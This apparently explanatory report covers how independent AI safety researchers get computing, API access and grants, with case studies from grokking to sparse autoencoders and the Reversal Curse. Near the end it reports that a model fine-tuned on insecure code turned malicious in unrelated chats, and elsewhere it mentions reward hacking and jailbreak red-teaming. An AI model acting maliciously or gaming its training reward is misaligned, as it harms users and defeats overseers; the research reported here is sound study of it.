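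Almost half of what Anthropic spends on a fellow's stipend and computing goes to computing. The example project spends about 4% of its budget on GPUs and tokens. Anthropic evidently expects a full-time researcher to make good use of much more computing than most small grants include. Some of the difference may also reflect the kind of work, since Anthropic picks projects that match its own research priorities.

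OpenAI (2026) is running a pilot Safety Fellowship from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing support, API credits and a mentor, but the announcement doesn't give amounts. Applicants needed references but no particular qualifications. Applications closed on May 3, and OpenAI promised decisions by July 25, so an applicant could wait twelve weeks for an answer and another seven to start.

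Neither fellowship offers much special access to models. OpenAI's fellows can't use its internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open-weight models and public APIs. A fellow has a mentor inside the company and a larger budget, but mostly runs experiments that an outsider with the same money could run.

Organisations other than laboratories also pay for computing. Constellation, a nonprofit research centre in Berkeley, offers each Astra Fellow who runs experiments about $15,000 a month for computing, plus a stipend of $8,400 a month.

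### What an API leaves out

OpenAI lists interpretability, including how models work mechanistically, among the subjects its credits can support, but the ordinary API gives no access to a model's weights or activations. A researcher with credits for this work would have to infer the mechanism from the model's behaviour or study the internals of an open-weight model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also generally charge for a model's reasoning as output but return only a summary of it, or nothing. Researchers therefore can't run Perez's test on the hidden reasoning, because they can't see the actual steps or insert a mistake into them. They can still ask a model to write out its steps in the visible answer, but those steps may play a different role from the hidden ones.

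Even a model's visible answers have become harder to control. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, a model nearly always picks the token it rates most likely, so the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*, and requests that include them fail. Experimenters who relied on a temperature of zero now have to send each prompt several times and average the results.

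Token probabilities (logprobs) are another useful output. With logprobs, one request may be enough to show that a model gives a dishonest answer a 3% probability, whereas estimating that figure to within about half a percentage point by repeated sampling takes about 1,000 requests. Google used to advertise logprobs on its page for researchers, but they don't appear in the June 2026 version. Google may still provide them for some models, so it's worth checking before choosing a model for work that needs them.

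### Fine-tuning closed models

Fine-tuning through an API used to let outsiders change a closed model as well as send it prompts. Customers uploaded examples and paid to use the private version that the company trained on them. They never received the weights and might not have known exactly how the company trained the model. Alignment researchers have still used these services to test whether narrow training changes a model's behaviour in unrelated situations.

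OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it cut off organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training until January 6, 2027. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one customer guessed that the company wanted to save money and complained that it was giving up much of the appeal of its services.

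Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that happens on January 14, so a model trained on the last permitted day would work for only eight days. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an earlier shutdown date of October 23, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

Anthropic doesn't offer fine-tuning through its API. For a while, customers could fine-tune one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. Amazon moved the model to "legacy" status in its main regions on March 10, 2026, which ended new fine-tuning there, and withdrew it on September 10, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Anthropic's help page for researchers, dated six days after new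 fine-tuning ended in those regions, on March 16, still referred them to Bedrock.

Google is the exception, because customers can still fine-tune Gemini models through its cloud platform. The ordinary Gemini API has had no model available for fine-tuning since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* illustrates the process with Gemini 3.5 Flash and recommends at least 100 to 500 training examples. Customers can choose an "adapter size", which suggests that Google trains a small addition to the model, much as LoRA does. A new customer who wants to fine-tune a fairly recent closed model from one of these three companies therefore has to use Google's. For most other fine-tuning experiments, LoRA on an open-weight model is now the practical choice.

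### Retired models and replication

A closed model can disappear while people are still studying it. These are some recent retirements, with each model's age counted from the date in its version name:

| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
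| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 days | Almost 15 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. GPT-4.1 and the last versions of GPT-4o got only three months, and OpenAI doesn't explain why in its deprecation list. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, so they are a poor choice for a long study.

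Once a model is retired, exact replication is impossible. If a researcher spends six months on experiments and another six getting the paper through review, the model may be gone when a reviewer asks for one more control. Retirement also affects studies that use one model to grade the answers of others, because a replacement grader may be stricter or more lenient, and this can look like a change in the models being graded. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies.

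Researchers can prepare for a model's withdrawal by recording its exact version and publishing every prompt and answer. Other people can then still check the analysis, though they can't try new prompts. If the researchers also repeat the main experiment on an open-weight model, others can rerun it there. Amazon withdrew the largest Llama 3.1 from Bedrock in July 2026, but anyone with enough hardware can still run a downloaded copy.

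Researchers can sometimes use a retired model for a few more months by buying access through another company. Amazon plans to keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock until April 8, 2027, more than four months after Anthropic retired it. But new customers can't use a model once Bedrock classes it as legacy, so researchers need to set up access before then. Existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using the model, and the price may rise towards the end.

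Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. It promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring a model back later, but outside researchers can't run experiments on stored weights.

Researchers can request API access to a few retired models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant requests for API access "liberally". It chose this model partly because researchers and users found its character unusually interesting, and it hasn't promised to do the same for others. Anthropic's help page has a form for requesting "certain retired models", but doesn't name them. The form is separate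 from the credit programme, and users pay normal API prices. Someone replicating a study of Opus 3 therefore has a good chance of getting access, but someone replicating a study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have to apply to find out whether it is available.

### Suspended accounts and the safe harbour

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. It often involves jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, and these can look the same whether a researcher or a criminal sends them. Receiving credits does not by itself exempt researchers from Anthropic's or OpenAI's usage policy.

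Anthropic's enforcement team acts when an organisation's prompts reach certain "violation rate thresholds", which the help page doesn't specify. If the rate is a share of all prompts, people who only do red-teaming are the most likely to reach them. Two hundred forbidden prompts would be 20% of a researcher's 1,000 requests but only 0.02% of a business's million. Anthropic also advises research programmes with several members to share one account. This makes the credits easier to divide, but everyone could lose access because of one member's red-teaming.

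A researcher whose OpenAI account is suspended can appeal through the help centre if they think the suspension was a mistake. The appeal goes to OpenAI itself, and its FAQ gives no deadline for an answer. A successful appeal might not help a researcher on a six-month grant much if it takes two months.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes protecting good-faith researchers from lawsuits and suspension. Companies would not decide what counts as good faith "at the sole discretion" of their own staff, as Meta and Anthropic did. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which compares the idea to existing protections for cybersecurity testers.

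The companies have since made narrower concessions. Anthropic offers two routes and still makes the decision in both. Someone who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process, and Anthropic will label the account if it agrees. This comes close to the technical safe harbour, but only for people with a contact inside the company. Anthropic directs other people working on jailbreaks to its bug bounty, which rewards finding weaknesses. That may suit someone searching for jailbreaks, but it is less useful to someone who needs many forbidden prompts to measure how often a model deceives its users.

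*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting researchers only if they follow disclosed testing rules, report problems responsibly, avoid misusing sensitive information, and show afterwards that they did so. These conditions are meant to stop people from escaping the rules just by claiming to be researchers. Companies could start without waiting for a law, by publishing what testing they allow and promising not to retaliate against people who report vulnerabilities.

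Somebody would still have to check whether the researcher met the conditions. Anthropic says it can't answer everyone who applies for $1,000, so it seems unlikely to review every disputed account individually. Checking might take less work if researchers registered their accounts and planned tests beforehand, since the enforcement team could compare the prompts with the plan.

A safe harbour can also be part of a contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests this for outside evaluators who work within a company, with terms stating which activities are protected and when protection ends. It also warns that negotiating these terms makes agreements more complex and expensive. An evaluation organisation may be able to afford a lawyer, but legal fees could easily exceed a researcher's $1,000 in credits.

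### Whether company credits threaten independence

The California report values outside evaluation partly because it is free of "commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers". Free credits create a small entanglement. Anthropic decides which topics have high priority and can reject an application for any reason, and Google can withdraw credits and access at its discretion. Researchers already face pressure because they could lose their accounts, and the hope of another award adds to it.

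Company funding can also distort a field without anyone feeling pressure. If a company pays for ten studies of jailbreaks and none that check whether its own safety tests work, the published evidence will be lopsided even if every study is honest.

The worry about credits is mostly answered by the fact that $1,000 is not much money and the same tokens are on sale to everyone. A researcher whom Anthropic turns down can buy them with part of a grant, and Anthropic's help page recommends buying tokens while an application is pending. Suspension is still a problem, because a researcher who has lost an account can't buy tokens for it either.

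The concern is more serious for fellowships. An Anthropic fellow depends on the company for rent, computing and a mentor, works on a project that matches its priorities and may hope for a job there. In return, the fellow learns from people who know the models well. Anthropic says that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers, so the programme does lead to public research, but readers can't tell from that figure which questions the fellows decided not to ask.

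*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that excluding every evaluator with past connections to a developer would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the expertise. It points to US rules for financial auditors, which specify the financial, employment and business relationships that compromise independence. For a small project, a reasonable equivalent would be to disclose any credits, stipend or mentor the developer provided, and whether the developer saw the paper before publication.

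Funders can reduce researchers' dependence on AI companies by paying for tokens, as BlueDot does with small grants and Constellation does on a larger scale. Constellation has some ties to the labs, since it also provides workspace for OpenAI's fellows. Researchers still need the company to keep their accounts open, regardless of who pays for the tokens.

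## What small grants and small open models produced

Several of the best-known results in independent alignment research didn't depend on a company account, because the researchers used small open-weight models or trained tiny ones themselves. They usually thank their funders but seldom report the full cost.

### How a tiny network learned to add

Grokking is when a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly starts getting the new ones right. People who worry that a dangerous ability might appear in a model without warning want to know whether something measurable happens first. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked for such a sign in a network small enough to reverse-engineer. Neel Nanda and two of his four co-authors described themselves as independent researchers.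 The other two, Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt, were at the University of California, Berkeley.

The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but with a single layer. The dimensions in the paper imply about 227,000 parameters, roughly 30,000 times fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model. The network learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 comes to 37. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training example right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the data to do nearly as well on the others.

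Nanda worked out the method the network had learned. For each number a, it stores the sine and cosine of an angle:

angle of a = 2π × k × a / 113

Here k is a fixed whole number, the frequency. This is like a clock hand that moves k/113 of a turn for every unit. The network then combines the values for the two inputs using trigonometric identities taught in school. If A and B are the two angles, one of these is:

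cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

The result is the hand's position for the sum. Going past 113 makes no difference, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the sum's, so the right answer gets the maximum score of 1.

A single frequency would leave very little margin between the right answer and some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands less than a hundredth of a turn from the right one and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens the margin by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the one that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

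The researchers tested their explanation of the network in several ways, because a neat explanation can easily be wrong. They found that the network's representation of the input numbers had significant strength at only six frequencies, and that its later stages used five of them. The output stage used ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the predicted formulas explained between 93% and 98% of the variation along them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 also closely followed a simple formula with one frequency.

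The best evidence for the explanation is that it passed two tests, which a wrong explanation would be unlikely to do. When the researchers removed everything from the network's output except the five frequencies, its loss (a measure of error) fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions instead, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from blind guessing.

Nanda and colleagues could then go back through the training run and measure how well the network would do with only those five frequencies, or without them. The trigonometric method formed gradually between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while the test results barely moved. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights cleared away the memorised answers. The researchers had to understand the finished network before they could measure this gradual change, and they could not predict when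 the jump would come.

Nanda and colleagues name no funder, hardware or cost in their paper's main text or acknowledgements. Their code is in a Colab notebook. The main training run takes about 6 × 10^14 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A free T4 GPU running at a tenth of its top speed could finish that in about 15 minutes. Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual effort, so time and skill mattered much more than hardware.

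Nanda developed some of that skill during his time at Anthropic, a frontier laboratory. He thanks its interpretability team, especially Chris Olah, for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened". The notebook was free, but a funder who wanted more results like this one would have had to find a way to provide similar mentorship.

Other researchers have extended the work, with some difficulty. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) built on it to study other mathematical operations, because the trigonometric method is specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that exact analysis is harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic, and that addition and multiplication need different progress measures. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that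 it is still difficult to fully explain how transformers and large language models do modular addition, particularly in theory.

### The first sparse autoencoders for language models

The neurons in a language model are usually much harder to read. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to overlap them. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to pull the concepts apart. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input, in this case the activations at one place in a language model:

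features = ReLU(M × activations + b)

reconstruction = transpose of M × features

loss = squared reconstruction error + α × sum of the features

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts M and b, and each row of M is the direction of one feature. The last term penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once; "sparse" means that only a few are active at a time. A higher α gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one recognisable thing.

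In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues mainly tested sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two open-weight models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They built on an earlier report by Lee Sharkey, who also co-wrote this paper, and two others. One feature they found responded only to apostrophes, and removing it mostly made the model less likely to write "s" next.

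They used GPT-4 to check thousands of features without reading them all. They gave GPT-4 passages that activated a feature, and it wrote a description. GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activity in other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. On average, the features scored well above neurons and other standard decompositions in early layers, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last.

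The reconstruction also lost information. When the researchers replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's version, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so this is a substantial loss, and the features presumably missed some of the information the model uses.

A training run took less than an hour on one Nvidia A40 GPU. Cunningham and colleagues don't give a total cost, but their acknowledgements show how many sources a small project can need:

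- OpenAI's researcher programme gave the API credits for scoring features.
- CoreWeave, a cloud company, gave the computing through EleutherAI, a nonprofit known for open models.
- The LTFF supported Logan Riggs, and an Open Philanthropy grant supported Robert Huben.
- Hoagy Cunningham had help from MATS.

EleutherAI's involvement makes this a borderline case, though the three lead authors all gave Gmail addresses. The work also depended in a small way on OpenAI, whose public API returned token probabilities for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, so the team had to use the weaker model for the predictions.

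### Joseph Bloom's change of plan

In July 2023, Manifund regrantors gave Joseph Bloom $25,000. Manifund says he had already worked as an independent researcher for six months and that the grant paid for six more. He studied trajectory models, which learn from records of an agent's behaviour, hoping to find out how a network represents a goal.

In a progress report on Manifund, Bloom wrote that he and a collaborator, Jay Bailey, had found and altered a representation of a simulated grid world inside one such model. He had also helped show how the language model GPT-J stores the spelling of words. But progress had been slow, and he didn't feel he could claim to have "moved the needle" on alignment or interpretability. He asked his two main funders and Nanda whether he should switch to sparse autoencoders on language models, and they agreed that he should.

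Bloom then joined MATS, with Nanda and Arthur Conmy as his mentors, and in early 2024 released *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. GPT-2 Small is an old OpenAI model with open weights that many interpretability researchers already knew well. He trained twelve autoencoders, one for each layer, with about 25,000 features each. When he replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's loss rose from 3.3 to at most 3.6, depending on the layer. For the worst layer, perplexity rose from about 27 to 36.

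A week earlier, training one autoencoder had taken him 20 hours and about $10 on a rented GPU. He then made it smaller, trained it on less text and followed some advice Anthropic had published, which cut a run to three hours. At the same hourly price, each run would have cost about $1.50, and all twelve about $18, not counting failed runs or later analysis. In his progress report, he had estimated about $400 for a set of twelve and thought his earlier computing budget of $10,000 a year might be two to five times too low.

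Within a day of the release, a reader found a mistake in Bloom's code that meant one of the techniques Bloom had credited for the improvement wasn't working as he had thought. Bloom investigated, found that the autoencoders were still quite good, and corrected the post. Someone might have caught the mistake in a private project too, but probably not as quickly.

The $52,000 Lightspeed award helped to fund Bloom's autoencoder work, although Lightspeed had approved it for something else. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists it as "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study". But Bloom wrote in his progress report that Lightspeed had given him another six months of funding, which he expected to spend continuing the autoencoder work, and the release credits both Lightspeed and Manifund. The autoencoders can't be credited to Lightspeed alone, because Bloom switched to them during the Manifund grant.

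Bloom also couldn't have proposed this project in his applications, because Lightspeed's deadline was in early July 2023 and Cunningham and colleagues didn't publish until September. If either funder had held him to his original plan, it would have paid for more work on trajectory models, which he no longer thought was the best use of his time.

Visitors to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, could still browse Bloom's autoencoders on its *0-RES-JB* page in 2026. Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500 from Manifund regrantors, in the same month as Bloom's grant. Bloom also helps to maintain SAE Lens, a free library for training and studying autoencoders, which got part of a $7,000 grant from Nanda in August 2025.

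### The laboratories' versions and the later doubts

Anthropic was working on the same idea. According to the references in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), it published its first autoencoder paper in October 2023, a month after Cunningham and colleagues, and a study of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. The Claude study needed a closed model's activations, so no outsider could have done it. OpenAI also published work on scaling the method.

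The method worked well enough on tiny models for laboratories to use it on large ones, but it has been less useful than its early supporters hoped. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and describes several problems.

The most awkward finding for the early papers came from comparing autoencoders trained on real language models with autoencoders trained on models whose weights were random. In several settings, the overall interpretability scores were similar. A random model has learned nothing, so a good score doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model learned. This weakens any claim that rests mainly on average scores. The evidence for the apostrophe feature doesn't rest on scores alone, because Cunningham and colleagues also tested what happened when they removed it.

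Another problem is absorption, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" might not activate on a particular word because another feature already covers it. A researcher who looks only at the first feature would wrongly conclude that the information is missing.

Simpler methods have also done better than autoencoder features at some practical tasks. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, researchers tried to change the language the model replied in. A direction calculated by subtracting the average activations for different languages scored 84.5, while the equivalent method using autoencoder features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two methods used different layers, so the features may not explain the whole gap. Autoencoder features also looked good at classifying text until researchers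 compared them with stronger methods that used the original activations.

Autoencoders may still be worth using when nobody knows what to look for. A researcher can train a simple detector for a known concept, but not for one that hasn't occurred to them. This use is narrower than listing all of a model's features, which Cunningham and colleagues hoped might one day guarantee safety.

### Timaeus

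Timaeus started with a larger question, and no single experiment can show whether it has succeeded. Its founders proposed "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. They suspected that the important structure appears in phase transitions, relatively sudden changes like the one in grokking, and wanted to detect them with singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics.

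On Manifund, they proposed to spend six months finding out whether the approach was viable. They planned to finish studying phase transitions in some toy models, repeat the analysis on a known mechanism in language models and then try a wider range of networks. They also planned to hire outside researchers and to assess privately whether the work could speed up dangerous capabilities. They would judge their output by the papers they submitted.

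Four regrantors gave $143,200, or almost $24,000 for each month of the plan. By October the founders had announced a new organisation, Timaeus, which soon hired several research assistants and held a conference in November. Richardson writes in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that Timaeus's researchers and their collaborators have since published numerous papers and given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

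More money soon followed. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* lists the next award as $455,000 from SFF. The published list of awards splits this into $426,000 through SFF's own round and $29,400 through Lightspeed.

Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders of Timaeus, told Jesse Richardson, who worked for Manifund, that Manifund's funding let the team "start months earlier than we otherwise would have". Hoogland was in a good position to know, but he was also thanking a funder. Richardson, who labelled his judgements low-confidence, thought Timaeus would probably have got the later funding anyway.

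The dates support a modest version of the claim. When the founders posted their proposal, they had no other funding but had already applied to Lightspeed and SFF. Manifund's money came in August and SFF's award that autumn, so the grant probably saved two to four months. It may have done more, because Hoogland was fairly sure that Manifund's public support had helped him win the later grants. If SFF would otherwise have rejected them, the founders might have had to wait for another round or give up on the organisation.

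One of the regrantors, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland at MATS and was listed as an adviser to Timaeus, so he was not a disinterested judge.

The research's success is harder to judge. In a later funding request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus said the first project had validated the approach. Richardson agreed, but both had reasons to want that answer. Later grants show that other funders were convinced, which is useful evidence, but they don't show that anyone can now make a large model safer by studying its phase transitions.

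### Smaller grants since 2025

More recent grants are harder to trace from budget to result. Manifund's public list gives the date, title and amount of each grant, but not how the researcher planned to spend the money or what the project achieved. In March 2026, for example, Nanda gave about $8,000 for "Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions". Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by cheating, and the project apparently aimed to prevent it by changing the training. At $3.99 an hour, $8,000 would rent one GPU for about twelve weeks.

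Even when a project succeeds, the grant amount doesn't necessarily show its full cost, because many of these grants cover one expense near the end. Ryan Kidd gave $900 for a student to present interpretability work at a conference, and about $1,000 towards a poster that somebody had already presented. The second grant can't have made the poster possible, though it may encourage people to take similar risks.

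BlueDot Impact says that most of its early rapid grants went to people running evaluations, training small models and repeating other people's safety research. Repeating a published experiment is a good use of a few hundred dollars, because the design already exists and a failure to reproduce the result is informative, though such work rarely becomes well known.

The clearest recent example with a known budget is a survey of AI safety research. Gavin Leech asked Manifund for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update it. According to Richardson, Leech got $9,000 from Nanda and Kidd, $5,000 from Open Philanthropy and $12,000 from other donors. The update came out in December 2024 and got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition. Leech didn't produce the polished version for policymakers that he had offered at the higher price, and he put the spare money towards the 2025 edition.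 Richardson would still have supported the grant had he known all this, but Nanda was less enthusiastic.

### Whether small-model results hold in larger models

Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same method in networks with different numbers of layers, different prime numbers and different amounts of training data. That is good evidence about small networks trained to do modular addition, but a language model learns arithmetic from text, alongside thousands of other things, and may have several ways of getting an answer. The general lesson that a smooth change inside a network can produce a sudden change in its test results probably does carry over, though it needs checking in each new case.

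The method for training autoencoders carried over to larger models better than the claims about it did. Laboratories could train autoencoders on much larger models, but the features that Bloom found in GPT-2 Small describe only that model. Larger models also let researchers try harder and more useful tasks, and some of the disappointing comparisons came from those tasks. A 70-million-parameter model, for example, can't follow an instruction to answer in another language reliably enough to make that a useful test.

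An independent researcher can cheaply test whether an effect persists as models get larger. The Pythia models come in a range of sizes up to 12 billion parameters, all trained in much the same way, and the largest needs about 24 GB of memory at 16 bits. If an effect gets stronger or stays the same from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the researcher has some reason to expect it in a bigger model. If it fades at 1 billion, others can avoid the expense of looking for it in much larger models. Either result is little evidence about behaviour that appears only in models trained to reason or to work as agents, which the researcher would need to study in models that can do those things.

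### What the money changed

The grants look less decisive in light of other people's work. Several groups were already studying grokking in 2022, so somebody else might well have explained modular addition within a few years. Anthropic's paper shows that sparse autoencoders would have reached the field in 2023 without Cunningham and colleagues. The independent team contributed a version that anyone could repeat on a cheap GPU, with public code and models. Bloom added a finished set of autoencoders that people could use without training their own.

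Bloom mentioned in his report that he wasn't taking MATS's funding, which suggests that MATS could have paid for part of the same period. The early Manifund grant would have been harder to replace, because it kept him in the field before he had a mentor or a popular subject.

These projects are well known because they succeeded. Three or four known successes among the 201 projects that Manifund's regrantors have backed would be consistent with a success rate of 2% or of 50%. A disappointing project can go unnoticed even when the researcher is honest about it. Bloom's first few months of work on trajectory models were disappointing, but most people now know him for his work on autoencoders and would learn about the earlier project only by reading his old progress report.

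Late reporting makes this worse. In August 2026, Hoogland posted the final report on Timaeus's next Manifund project, for which he had asked for $670,000. The funded work had stopped more than a year earlier. Researchers whose projects failed have even less reason to report promptly.

The last column of the table is a judgement about what would have been hardest to replace.

| Case | Model | Who paid or donated | Known computing cost | Scarcest resource |
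|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking in modular addition | One layer, about 227,000 parameters | No funder named | Not stated; probably under $1 for the main run | Skill learned from mentors at Anthropic |
| First sparse autoencoders | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | LTFF, Open Philanthropy, MATS, OpenAI, CoreWeave | Under an hour on one GPU per run | Paid time for several researchers at once |
| Bloom's autoencoders | GPT-2 Small | Manifund donors and regrantors, Lightspeed | About $18 for the final runs | Paid time he was free to redirect |
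| Timaeus's first project | Toy models and small networks | Four Manifund regrantors | Not stated | Salaries before larger funders had decided |
| Reward-hacking project, 2026 | Not stated | Neel Nanda, through Manifund | Grant of about $8,000, use not stated | Unknown without a published result |

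## What cheap API access to commercial models produced

Nanda and Bloom could use tiny models because they wanted to know what happens inside a network. Other researchers wanted to know how a large commercial model behaves after a little extra training, and for that they needed the company's own model. OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-3 and GPT-4o. While its fine-tuning service was open to everyone, outsiders paid only for the tokens they used:

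cost = (examples × tokens per example × passes × training price) + (answers × tokens per answer × output price) + grading

A pass is one run through all the training examples. OpenAI launched GPT-4o fine-tuning in 2024 at $25 per million training tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so generating 800 answers of 200 tokens each cost $2.40. Grading usually means paying another model to score the answers.

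### The Reversal Curse

The first well-known example is *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, September 2023), which showed that a language model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

"The Reversal Curse" used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, so that the facts about them couldn't already be in a model's training data. Thirty facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty always put the description first, and a further thirty appeared in both orders, in case the model needed to see that facts can be reversed. With 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used, the dataset had 3,600 examples.

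The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's API and asked it questions in both orders. These are the results for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters:

| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The researchers found no sign that the model had even partly learned the reversed facts. The probability it assigned to the correct name was not detectably different from the probability it assigned to a random name from the dataset. More paraphrases, a dataset of 40,000 examples and other model sizes didn't help. Llama-7B, an open-weight model, failed in the same way. Models could infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt.

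Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with questions about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. They considered this evidence tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI might have trained it to avoid questions about individuals.

The experiments were probably cheap. OpenAI's old price list gives $30 per million tokens for training the largest GPT-3 model. If the examples averaged 30 tokens, ten passes through them came to about 1.1 million tokens, so one run cost about $32. Three runs on each of four model sizes would have cost about $110, and 20 trial runs on the smallest model about $9. The GPT-4 test needed roughly 36,000 short requests, which would have cost another $130 to $180. On these estimates, the main experiments on OpenAI's models cost less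 than $350, about a third of today's usual $1,000 credit award.

Paying the researchers cost far more. The seven authors included Meg Tong, who gave her affiliation as independent, and others at four universities, the UK AI Safety Institute (now UK AISI) and Apollo Research. They thanked OpenAI for credits, the Center for AI Safety for hardware, MATS for extensive support and Open Philanthropy for part of the funding. They don't name the grant, but Open Philanthropy lists three, totalling $443,716, for research led by Owain Evans, the senior author. That research asked whether models have situational awareness (knowledge of what they are and where they are running), and the money covered salaries, office space and computing. Two of the authors first noticed the reversal problem while studying situational awareness, so the grants probably helped to pay for the discovery.

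Researchers would have learned about the problem without Berglund and colleagues' paper. A few days after it appeared, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published the same finding from models they had trained from scratch. Roger Grosse and colleagues found related evidence in private models at about the same time. Berglund and colleagues contributed a clear demonstration, a memorable name and a dataset that others could use.

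Later work suggests that the problem comes from training most language models to predict each token from the ones before it. When an example puts the name first, they get no practice at predicting the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text running both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computing, so the curse is not a permanent limit on language models.

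### How training on bad code changed GPT-4o

Evans also leads Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In February 2025 he, Jan Betley and six others reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

Betley called the result "a totally accidental finding" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The group had been studying whether models know anything about their own behaviour. A model fine-tuned on examples of risky choices, for instance, described itself as "bold", although the examples never mentioned risk. The researchers then trained a model on insecure code and asked it to rate its code's security out of 100. It answered 15. It rated its own alignment at 40, and they started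 to wonder whether it really was misaligned.

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for simple Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The researchers adapted the data from a dataset that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. None of the examples mentioned harming people or taking over the world.

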